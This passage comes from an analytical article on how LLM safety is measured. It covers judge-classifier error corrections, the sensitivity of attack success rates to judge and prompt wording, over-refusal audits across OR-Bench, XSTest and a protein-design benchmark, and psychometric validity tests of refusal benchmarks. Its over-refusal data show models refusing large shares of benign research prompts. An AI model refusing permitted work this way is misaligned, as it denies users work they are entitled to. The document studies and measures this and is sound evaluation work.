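corrected rate = observed rate × precision / recall

The HarmBench classifier flagged about 315 of Gao's 596 responses (52.9%). The corrected rate is 52.9% × 0.835 / 0.974, or about 45%. Qwen2.5 7B flagged about 50 (8.4%), and its corrected rate, 8.4% × 0.940 / 0.174, is also about 45%. Both corrected rates match the human rate.

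They have to match here because the precision and recall come from the same responses being corrected. The formula becomes useful when people label only a random sample of a larger set. For example, a researcher with 5,000 responses might have people label 300 and use the results to correct the rate for all 5,000.

Gao recommends multiplying by precision alone. This works tolerably for the HarmBench classifier, giving 44%, because the classifier misses very little. For Qwen2.5 7B it gives 8%, which is no help, and Gao acknowledges that the correction does not fix low recall.

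A judge's precision depends on how many of the responses are harmful, so a figure taken from an earlier paper may not apply to a new model. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless responses. In Gao's data, nearly half of the responses were harmful, so correct flags far outnumbered false alarms. Suppose a safer model gives harmful responses 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 responses, the classifier will flag about 49 of the 50 harmful ones and 152 of the 950 harmless ones. Its precision is now 24%, although the classifier has not changed. The observed rate is 20%, and correcting it with the earlier precision of 0.835 gives 17%, more than three times the true rate.

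The judge's error rates among harmful responses and among harmless ones do not depend on this mix. Rearranging the formula for the measured rate in the previous section gives a correction that uses them directly:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the safer model, this is (20.1% − 16%) / (97.4% − 16%), or 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with both error rates estimated from human-labelled responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating prevalence with an imperfect test.

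The method cannot reliably correct the results of a very poor judge. For Qwen2.5 3B, the gap between the two rates is only about 5 points, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 19 points after correction. The method also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same on new responses.

### Error rates that change with the responses

That assumption can fail when only the style of the responses changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news and stories. New human labels agreed with the originals for at least 99% of the responses in each style, so the rewriting had barely affected how harmful they were.

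Rewriting responses as stories affected the four judges' verdicts, while reformatting them as bullet points made little difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. It also flagged fewer of the harmless responses as stories. Together, these changes cut the share of responses it flagged from 55% to 39%. A model that tended to answer in a narrative style would therefore look 16 percentage points safer than an equally harmful model that did not.

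The other judges gave different results. ShieldGemma missed 50% of the original harmful responses and 70% of the stories, while LLaMA Guard 3 missed slightly fewer but raised more false alarms. With only 50 harmful responses, each one is worth two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The HarmBench classifier's jump is 12 responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a much larger scale, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran 100 HarmBench requests on four open models, both directly and under several attacks. People rated the responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama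 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

Gao found the same classifier to be 90% accurate. Much of the difference probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose their responses. To save labelling effort, they showed people only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT's small fine-tuned model, had flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and left the contested cases. "Coin flip" fairly describes the judges' accuracy on those cases, but not on everything a model writes. The data also can't be used to estimate how many harmful responses StrongREJECT's model missed.

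The paper counts 1,437 of the labelled responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but the percentages printed beside these counts are swapped. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the ratings rise towards 5, which supports the counts. If the counts are right, nearly four in five responses that the first judge flagged were harmless.

False alarms on this scale can change which attack looks best. One attack in the study samples up to 10,000 responses per request, which gives a judge thousands of chances to be wrong. In one comparison, its success rate was the highest of all the attacks before the researchers corrected the rates for precision and the lowest afterward.

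Schwinn and colleagues also found requests on which almost all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong. A majority vote among the judges would not have corrected these errors.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

Papers often treat the wording of a judge model's instructions as a minor detail. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of these instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied every version to the same set of responses, which six models had given to 400 HarmBench requests.

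The measured rate of harmful responses for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of that range came from rephrasing the judge's instructions without changing their structure or the role they gave the judge. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version of the instructions (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%). The models at the two ends of the ranking, however, almost never changed places. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment does not show which version is best.

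Zhang treats the rephrased instructions as equivalent, but some of them may have sounded stricter than others. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) dealt with this problem more carefully in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. Their judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether the behaviour broke a written safety policy. The researchers rewrote the policy, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved its meaning. The researchers also reran the original prompt to measure how often a verdict changed when the wording didn't. For GPT-5.4 mini, this happened 6.8% of the time.

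Beyond this background rate, equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. The largest effect came from moving the exceptions to the front of the policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, as it should. DeepSeek V3.2, the judge with the 9.1% figure, changed 70.5% of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient. This makes it hard to accept Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react about as strongly to one kind of change as to the other.

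The strongest judge tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after an equivalent rewrite than after a rerun, though reruns alone changed 6.3% of its verdicts. Better judges may therefore be less sensitive to wording, but this result covers only one judge on one kind of task.

Other studies also suggest that the choice of judge sometimes matters little. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that act in physical settings, rescored the responses of five models with two other recent judges, and no score moved by more than 1.5 points. Its judges use reference answers and detailed criteria for each item, which leave less room for interpretation. In *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark with images, the average success rate on one set of prompts was 33.1% according to one judge and 24.0% according to another, but the safest and least safe of the 12 models were the same under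 both judges.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) rescored stored responses with four judges and reached a similar conclusion. Because its success rates depend on the judge, it warns against comparing them with rates from papers that used another judge, and it bases its claims on differences measured with a single judge. This is sensible if the judge's error rates are about the same on both sides of the comparison.

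### The wording of the prompts

Researchers can also reword a request without changing its meaning. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset that a model had refused, and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models. Replacing a word that played no part in the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points, so asking again does not fully explain the effect. Because the effect varies so much between models, a benchmark's phrasing could also determine which of two similar models appears to over-refuse more.

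The direction of an effect may be more stable than its size. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more questions about criminal cases when the user claimed to be a lawyer or to work for a supreme court. In the cases tested, rephrasing the claim did not remove the effect, but for one model the number of refusals with the lawyer's introduction rose from 34 to 57 out of 200 after the rephrasing.

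*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) examines whether models that refuse equally often are equally consistent. The researchers took 2,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and two other sets and generated paraphrases, for a total of about 10,000 prompts. Mistral 7B refused 4.65% of them and Qwen 3 8B refused 4.66%. Mistral scored 40.88% and Qwen scored 0.40% on the "confusion rate", the researchers' measure of inconsistency.

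The confusion rate measures how differently a model processes refused prompts and similar accepted ones, so this result does not mean that Mistral contradicted itself a hundred times as often as Qwen. For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then calculated how differently the model represented and predicted the words in the two cases. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average difference is at least 0.75. The overall averages were fairly close, at 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, but the threshold turns that difference into a huge gap. The researchers also used a keyword list to identify refusals. The study gives a good reason to look beyond the over-refusal rate, but a simple count of paraphrase groups in which the model refused some prompts and accepted others would have been easier to interpret.

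### What a fixed set of prompts leaves open

These experiments show that changing only the procedure can reverse a ranking. The reversals are clearest for attack methods and for models with similar scores, while large differences between models mostly remain when the judge changes. A disagreement between two papers is therefore weak evidence that their prompts measure different things if the papers used different judges or allowed different numbers of attempts.

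The same experiments cannot establish whether other prompts would give the same ranking. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, while Zhang, Gao, and Schwinn and colleagues all used HarmBench. The size of the effects may also depend on the benchmark. In Zhang's experiment, the harmful rate on copyright requests changed by 39.6 points between versions of the instructions, while no other category changed by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up 100 of the 400 requests and, by a rough weighting, account for about four-fifths of the total change. On a benchmark without them, the 12 versions might have produced rates close to one another. Testing these possibilities would require running the same models on other benchmarks.

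## Audits that run the same models on several benchmarks

Researchers can test whether a ranking holds on other prompts by running the same models on several prompt sets with the same settings and judge. In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas published the largest audit of this kind, with about 7.1 million responses from what they count as 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

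Two of their four benchmarks, XSTest and the full version of OR-Bench, were built to test refusal. ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about 13 demographic groups, was built to test hate speech detectors, and BOLD, a set of sentence openings, was built to measure bias in generated text. Llama 3.3 70B labelled every response, and Qwen 2.5 32B labelled responses as a check.

ToxiGen supplies 74% of the prompts and XSTest about 0.13%. With 7.1 million responses, the rates on the larger benchmarks are very precise, but the responses come from only four benchmarks.

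BOLD cannot measure harmful compliance because all 7,201 of its prompts are harmless. The appendix lists a harmful compliance rate of 0.00% on BOLD for every model, but the rate is undefined (zero out of zero). A reader who averaged the four harmful compliance rates would get a figure a quarter too low for each model.

### Over-refusal on OR-Bench and XSTest

The appendix gives both rates for each model on each benchmark. These are the over-refusal rates for five of the models:

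| Model | BOLD | OR-Bench | ToxiGen | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 0.62% | 40.70% | 50.04% | 1.56% |
| Teuken 7B | 1.91% | 4.62% | 32.28% | 11.11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.80% | 11.12% | 17.08% | 4.22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.87% | 10.38% | 6.62% | 9.78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.03% | 0.80% | 3.32% | 0.44% |

Airavata, an Indian model built for Hindi, and Teuken, built for European languages, rank in opposite orders on two benchmarks. Airavata over-refuses almost nine times as often as Teuken on OR-Bench, but Teuken over-refuses seven times as often as Airavata on XSTest. A paper that used only one of these benchmarks would report a large difference between the two models, and the direction of that difference would depend on which benchmark it used.

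Most models move much less. Spearman's rank correlation measures this by ranking the models on each benchmark and comparing the two orders. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is approximately:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The appendix table has 22 rows, one more than the stated number of models. Over all 22, the squared differences in rank between OR-Bench and XSTest add up to 426.5, so the correlation is 0.76. Airavata ranks first on OR-Bench and fourteenth on XSTest, which contributes 13², or 169, to that total. Without Airavata, the correlation is 0.84. Over all 22 rows, the correlation is 0.82 between OR-Bench and ToxiGen and 0.70 between XSTest and ToxiGen.

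Much of the agreement behind these correlations comes from models that rarely over-refuse. Nine models refuse less than 1% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, and they include the eight models with the lowest over-refusal rates on XSTest. Among the other 13, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is only 0.06. With so few models, this estimate is very rough (the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6), and leaving out the lowest scorers tends to weaken a correlation. Still, in this audit, the two benchmarks agree on which models rarely over-refuse but show little agreement on how the rest rank.

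### The denominator for XSTest

The XSTest over-refusal rates in Al Hasan and Biswas's appendix may be too low. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so the share of safe prompts refused should be a multiple of 1/250, or 0.4%. Only one of the 18 non-zero rates in the table is a multiple of 0.4%, but all 18 are multiples of 1/450 after rounding. This suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided the number of refused safe prompts by all 450 prompts instead of by the 250 safe ones.

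The margins of error support this reading. The table gives Llama 3 8B's over-refusal rate as 4.22%, plus or minus 2.49 points, which is the margin for 250 prompts. With 450 prompts, it would be 1.86 points. The margins for harmful compliance on XSTest similarly fit 200 prompts, although those rates are also multiples of 1/450. The harmful compliance rates on OR-Bench can't have the total number of prompts as their denominator. Only 655 of its 81,014 prompts are toxic, which would cap the rate at 0.8%, but the table has rates as high as 29.71%.

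This is an inference from the printed figures, and only the raw counts could confirm it. If it is right, Llama 3 8B refused 19 of the 250 safe prompts, and its over-refusal rate would be 7.6% instead of 4.22%. Teuken's rate would be 20% instead of 11.11%, and Airavata's 2.8% instead of 1.56%. On the unsafe prompts, DeepSeek R1 7B's harmful compliance rate would be 28% instead of 12.44%.

Rescaling multiplies every XSTest over-refusal rate by 1.8, so the rank correlations stay the same but the comparison between benchmarks changes. Al Hasan and Biswas note that several models over-refuse substantially more on XSTest than on OR-Bench. This is true of 8 of the 22 models if "more" means any higher printed rate, and of 14 with the rescaled rates. Readers therefore need the denominators as well as the percentages to tell which benchmark is harder.

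Whichever denominator is correct, the effect of the benchmark varies greatly between models, and a single benchmark would have described Llama 2 7B fairly well but Airavata very badly. Across the four benchmarks in this audit, the standard deviation of the over-refusal rate is about 26 points for Airavata, 14 for Teuken and between 2 and 5 for Llama 2 7B. The variance calculation for several benchmarks assumed 10 points.

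Even these figures are hard to generalize, because Al Hasan and Biswas used four existing English-language datasets, a convenience sample of the benchmarks that researchers might write. Their audit can show that a particular result does not carry over from OR-Bench to XSTest, but not how often results fail to carry over in general. Adding two more datasets built for other purposes could have made the spread look much larger or smaller.

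### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

Al Hasan and Biswas call the near-zero correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032) their most fundamental result. They conclude that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts carries essentially no information about how it handles harmful ones.

The correlation seems to come from OR-Bench alone. The OR-Bench columns in the appendix give exactly −0.032 after removing the row for Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the main judge. Leaving out the judge would also explain why the table has 22 rows when the study covers 21 models.

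This is a Pearson correlation, which uses the rates themselves instead of ranks, so one extreme model can have a large effect on it. Airavata over-refuses about four times as often as any other model on OR-Bench and has a fairly high harmful compliance rate of 11.70%. Without Airavata, the correlation changes from −0.03 to −0.40. The rank correlation across all 21 models is −0.31. Both results suggest a moderate trade-off, in which models that over-refuse more tend to comply less with harmful requests.

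With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. But the 95% interval around −0.032 runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the data do not show that the two rates are unrelated. Cui and colleagues found a strong trade-off among 32 models on smaller subsets of the same benchmark, where models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

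Al Hasan and Biswas's advice to measure both over-refusal and harmful compliance does not depend on the correlation. Qwen 2.5 7B has low rates of both on OR-Bench (0.80% and 0.16%, respectively), while Airavata has high rates of both. Even if most models follow a trade-off, a reader who knows only one rate could badly misjudge either of these models.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that Qwen, like DeepSeek, is a permissive model family, one that seldom over-refuses but complies with more harmful requests. On OR-Bench, this description fits the two DeepSeek models, whose harmful compliance rates are 15.69% and 29.71%, but not the three Qwen 2.5 models, whose rates are all below 0.2%.

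### Agreement between the two judges

The two judges gave very similar over-refusal rates (r = 0.990). Llama 3.1 8B's rate on ToxiGen, for example, was 8.61% with one judge and 8.71% with the other. Agreement on harmful compliance was much weaker (r = 0.356). The same model's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% with the Llama judge and 1.12% with the Qwen judge, or roughly 140 and 1,400 harmful responses to the benchmark's 125,672 toxic prompts.

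Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the gap to hard-to-classify responses, such as those that open with a safety warning and then give some help. The range of the rates probably contributes too. Over-refusal rates run from 0% to 50%, so two judges' rates can differ by a point or so and still correlate strongly. Harmful compliance rates on ToxiGen never exceed 4.22%, and most are below 0.1%, so small disagreements can greatly weaken the correlation. A low correlation here does not mean that the judges disagreed about most responses, but a tenfold difference in a model's rate is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to quote that rate.

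To see which judge was more reliable, one author read 50 XSTest responses on which the judges reportedly disagreed. The author's labels matched the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. If the judges had disagreed on all 50, each label could have matched at most one of them, so the matches could not total 88. The appendix also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to read. The check therefore gives little reason to trust one judge over the other.

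Both judges also appear in the table of models, so each judged its own responses. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that judges may carry over biases from their own training.

### Matched prompts in biology

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude, which are available only through their developers' services or partners. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested many of these in May 2026, but only on computational protein design, a much narrower subject. It sent 141 prompts to 19 models and collected five responses to each prompt from each model. A panel of three language models judged the responses of 18 of them. One of the judges came from NVIDIA, so a separate panel of two judged the responses of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super.

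At least two unrelated benchmarks are called RefusalBench. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions that they cannot answer from the documents provided. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes another, an in-house test of 166 prompts on which a higher score mostly means fewer refusals.

The prompts in the biology benchmark form 47 matched sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same kind of task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but have different targets. The benign version uses a human protein with no known security concern, the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses one from a more tightly controlled organism or a toxin. ("Dual-use" research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.) If a model refuses only the dual-use version, the target is the likely reason.

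This is an advantage over comparing OR-Bench's harmless prompts with its toxic ones, which may differ in many other ways. But the matching is not perfect. In one example that Weidener and colleagues print, the benign and dual-use prompts also name different software and ask for different binding strengths. Small changes in wording can affect refusals, so some of the difference in refusals within a set may be unrelated to risk.

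The share of prompts refused ranges from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Weidener and colleagues call this the strict refusal rate, but they define it inconsistently. In their methods section, they define it as the share of direct refusals and non-responses, but the rates they publish count direct refusals and indirect ones, in which the model deflects or answers a different question. For GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts, the rate is 42.1% as published, 31.0% under the definition in the methods section, and 45.9% if all three kinds of response are counted.

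### Youden's J

The overall refusal rate treats all refusals alike. A model can raise it by refusing more dangerous requests or by refusing more ordinary research questions. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine that subtracts false alarms from correct detections:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses all prompts or none. The table also gives a version of J that replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 plainly harmful ones.

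| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | J | J with plainly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 74.6% | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
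| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 | 0.922 |

Grok 4.20 has the highest J but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. The six models with higher refusal rates all refuse more of the dual-use prompts, but they also refuse between 32% and 92% of the benign ones, compared with 3% for Grok. Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate, but it refuses dual-use and benign prompts at nearly the same rate.

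The comparison between two Claude versions also shows that a higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean greater safety. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that. The overall refusal rate still rose from 75.0% for Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7, mostly because the newer version refused more than twice as many benign prompts, and J fell from 0.667 to 0.234.

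J gives a false refusal the same weight as a missed dual-use request, and users may reasonably disagree with that weighting. Grok fails to refuse 18.3% of the dual-use prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses all of them, but its refusal rate on benign prompts is 29.3 percentage points higher than Grok's. If missing a dual-use request is more than 1.6 times as bad as refusing a benign one (29.3 ÷ 18.3), Sonnet does better than Grok.

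J also depends on the assumption that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues gave these prompts a legitimate research purpose, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether refusing them was correct or excessive. The 15 prompts in their separate control set are less ambiguous because they are open requests for harmful results, with no protective or medical purpose.

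When these 15 prompts replace the dual-use ones, Grok stays in first place but the order of the models below it changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview moves from eighth to second, and GPT-5.4 Mini drops from fifth to sixteenth. The scoring method may explain part of this change. A keyword classifier scored the 15 prompts, and it missed some hedged refusals when Weidener and colleagues compared it with the panel. GPT-5.4 Mini often refuses indirectly. But Gemini refused 96% of the plainly harmful prompts and 17% of the dual-use ones, a difference far too large for missed refusals to explain. The two prompt sets measure different abilities even though both concern dangerous biology.

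Grok's lead on the first version of J is also less certain than the published margins suggest. The margins treat the five responses to each prompt as independent, which gives 235 responses at each level of risk. If a model gave the same kind of response to a prompt all five times, there would effectively be only 47. The 95% margins would then be about 0.12 for Grok's J and 0.13 for Sonnet's, both larger than the 0.11 gap between them. The true uncertainty lies between these two cases.

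Sorting responses into refusals and everything else also hides a large difference between models. Grok and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each fully complied with 16.2% of the dual-use prompts. Grok refused nearly all the rest, while Gemini gave partial help, with caveats or omissions, on 64.3%. Grok therefore looks far safer than Gemini when measured by strict refusals, but no safer when measured by full compliance. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of the 18 models they class as frontier gave partial help on at least 10% of dual-use prompts. They have not yet assessed whether those answers contained anything dangerous.

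Tests of closed models through their developers' services measure the service a customer receives, which may combine a model with separate filters. Of the 2,223 Claude refusals in the main test, 99.8% received the same reason label, and on the plainly harmful prompts every Claude refusal came back as a notice from a content filter. A laboratory choosing a service needs these results, but they cannot show how the model itself was trained to respond.

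System prompts can also change how often a model refuses. In a smaller test with 36 of the prompts and a partly different panel of judges, Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by less than seven percentage points. Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing under three of the system prompts. Under the fourth, which told models to refuse when in doubt, it refused 86.7% of the requests, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (80.6%).

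## Statistical tests of whether refusal benchmarks measure the same thing

Al Hasan and Biswas's audit shows that two refusal benchmarks can rank the same models differently, but it covers too few benchmarks to establish whether refusal benchmarks generally measure one attribute. Psychologists have a standard way to check this for questionnaires. If several questionnaires all measure anxiety, people who score high on one should score high on the others (convergent validity). Scores should agree less with those from a questionnaire about something else, such as ambition (discriminant validity). Both checks go back to a 1959 paper by Campbell and Fiske, and two studies from autumn 2026 apply the same ideas to refusal.

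### What a rank correlation can show

Suppose that five models take three benchmarks, each with 100 harmful prompts, and refuse these shares of them:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 80% | 96% |
| B | 95% | 60% | 98% |
| C | 90% | 65% | 97% |
| D | 80% | 40% | 99% |
| E | 60% | 30% | 95% |

Spearman's rank correlation, the measure used in the previous section, depends only on the order of the models. Benchmarks 1 and 2 rank the models identically except that B and C are in the opposite order, so their correlation is 0.9, even though every model scores at least 19 points lower on the second. Two benchmarks can therefore differ greatly in difficulty and still rank models similarly by how much they refuse.

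The correlation between benchmarks 1 and 3 is only 0.1, but this is weak evidence that they measure different things, because the five scores on benchmark 3 all lie within four points of each other. With 100 prompts, a refusal rate of 97% has a standard error of 1.7 points, so another 100 prompts of the same kind could easily put the models in a different order.

Psychologists have a formula for this effect. The reliability of a benchmark is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. Noise then weakens the correlation between two benchmarks as follows:

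observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and both benchmarks have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.4. This calculation is for ordinary correlations and is only approximate for rank correlations. A weak correlation can therefore mean that two benchmarks measure different things, or that at least one of them barely separates the models.

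### Ten refusal benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They evaluated 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for aspects of safety. They then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. On four of the eight, the best model barely outscored the median one, and on the other four, scores depended mostly on whether a model followed the required answer format.

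Developers often describe a benchmark's purpose vaguely, so Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by concept themselves. They placed ten of the 48 sets of scores under refusal, including those from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. They split XSTest and OR-Bench in two, counting the unsafe prompts towards refusal and the safe ones towards over-refusal.

If the refusal benchmarks measured the same attribute, they should have ranked the models in roughly the same order, but many did not. Correlations between pairs of refusal benchmarks varied widely and were often near zero or negative. Benchmarks for the same capability agreed much more consistently. The main results held when the researchers separately analysed models released before and after October 2024.

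However, the refusal group contains different kinds of benchmarks. Some use plain requests, one uses requests altered by attacks, one uses translations into German, French and Spanish, and one is a multiple-choice test. Five different language models or classifiers judge the free-text responses. Each tested model gave only one response per prompt, at a temperature of 1, with a limit of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The experiments on judges and repeated attempts show that such choices can reorder similar models even when the prompts stay the same. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from these choices rather than from what the prompts measure.

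Desai and colleagues themselves warn against treating weak correlations as proof of bad benchmarks, because a safety concept may have many components. They give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. The score is useful even though the five signs it adds up, such as heart rate and breathing, need not rise and fall together. Similarly, a developer might train a model to be strict about weapons and relaxed about copyright. A weapons benchmark and a copyright benchmark would then give different results even if both measured refusal accurately.

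This is a good defence of the benchmarks, but not of a paper that used only one of them. If refusal has many aspects, a score for one aspect cannot support a claim about refusal in general.

### Shared format and shared concept

Psychologists also worry that two tests may agree because they use the same method. Desai and colleagues checked for this among their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. For each pair, they recorded whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format: multiple choice, free text matched against a reference answer, or free text scored by a language model. They then used these two variables in a regression to predict how strongly the benchmarks' rankings correlated. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model did the scoring, the format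 coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

This is weak evidence that the scoring method matters more than the subject, because the two almost coincide in this group. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a language model as judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The regression can therefore distinguish the two effects only through the one remaining refusal benchmark.

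That benchmark is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, and its model rankings are closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of free-text refusal benchmarks. Its correlation with a set of law school admission questions, for example, is 0.50. This is not very surprising, since a model that only has to answer "Option A" or "Option B" never has to decline a request. The result is a good reason not to substitute a multiple-choice test for a refusal test, but it is much weaker evidence on whether free-text refusal benchmarks agree with each other because they have similar judges. To find out, researchers would need to score the same refusal benchmarks with several judges and see which rankings correlated.

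### Item response theory

A rank correlation reduces each benchmark to one score per model. Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and aptitude exams, uses the response to every single prompt. In its simplest form, the chance that a model passes an item depends on two numbers, the model's ability θ (theta) and the item's difficulty b:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. On a refusal benchmark, an item is a harmful prompt and a model passes by refusing it. "Ability" then just means a tendency to refuse, and a "difficult" prompt is one that models often fail to refuse. Here are two models and two prompts:

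| | Plain request (b = −1) | Disguised request (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (θ = 1) | 88% | 27% |
| Model 2 (θ = 3) | 98% | 73% |

Both models do worse on the disguised request, but the second is ahead on both prompts. Under this theory, it would be ahead on any prompt, however hard. A benchmark of disguised requests and one of plain requests would give very different refusal rates but rank the models the same way.

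Suppose one model refuses 90% of copyright requests and 40% of malware requests, while another does the reverse. No set of prompt difficulties can produce this pattern if each model has a single ability. Each model must have two abilities, one for copyright and one for malware. The theory can therefore distinguish prompts that are merely harder from prompts that measure a different ability.

To apply it, researchers take a table of which models passed which items, hide some of the entries, estimate the abilities and difficulties from the rest, and test how well these estimates predict the hidden entries. Desai and colleagues did this for pairs of benchmarks, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen pass has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail. The table gives the average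 improvement from using separate abilities, so a larger number means the two benchmarks have less in common.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Improvement from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two benchmarks for the same safety concept, on average | 0.032 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

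Refusal benchmarks appear to agree more by this measure than by rank correlation. On average, a single ability predicts responses to a pair of refusal benchmarks almost as well as it does for a pair of reasoning benchmarks, and better than for pairs of safety benchmarks in general. This suggests that most refusal benchmarks have something in common, although there is no agreed threshold for a large improvement and the average may hide pairs that agree poorly.

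The last row is harder to interpret because a single-ability model can't represent two benchmarks that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues note this problem for benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour, and they reversed those scores before fitting the model. A cautious language model does well on refusal and badly on over-refusal. Unless the over-refusal scores were also reversed, the figure of 0.062 could reflect a single attribute, caution, rather than two separate ones.

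### One dimension or several in HarmBench

Even one benchmark can combine several attributes. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard that averages models' results on five datasets into one score. Four of the datasets test responses to harmful prompts.

Three of the four datasets are useless for this purpose because they are saturated, meaning that almost every model on the leaderboard passes almost every prompt. The average pass rates on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest are between 92% and 94%. These datasets might still separate weaker models, but for current ones, HELM Safety's information about refusal comes almost entirely from HarmBench, where the average pass rate is 67%.

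Stewart and colleagues analysed the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench prompts. In HELM Safety, two language models judged each response, which counted as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score. The prompts were 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. The researchers asked whether one ability per model could explain the passes and failures, or whether a separate ability for each type of prompt was needed.

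They compared the statistical models by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the actual outcome. Lower values are better. The last column below shows each log-loss converted to a typical probability. The first row shows the result of predicting a 67% chance of passing for every response.

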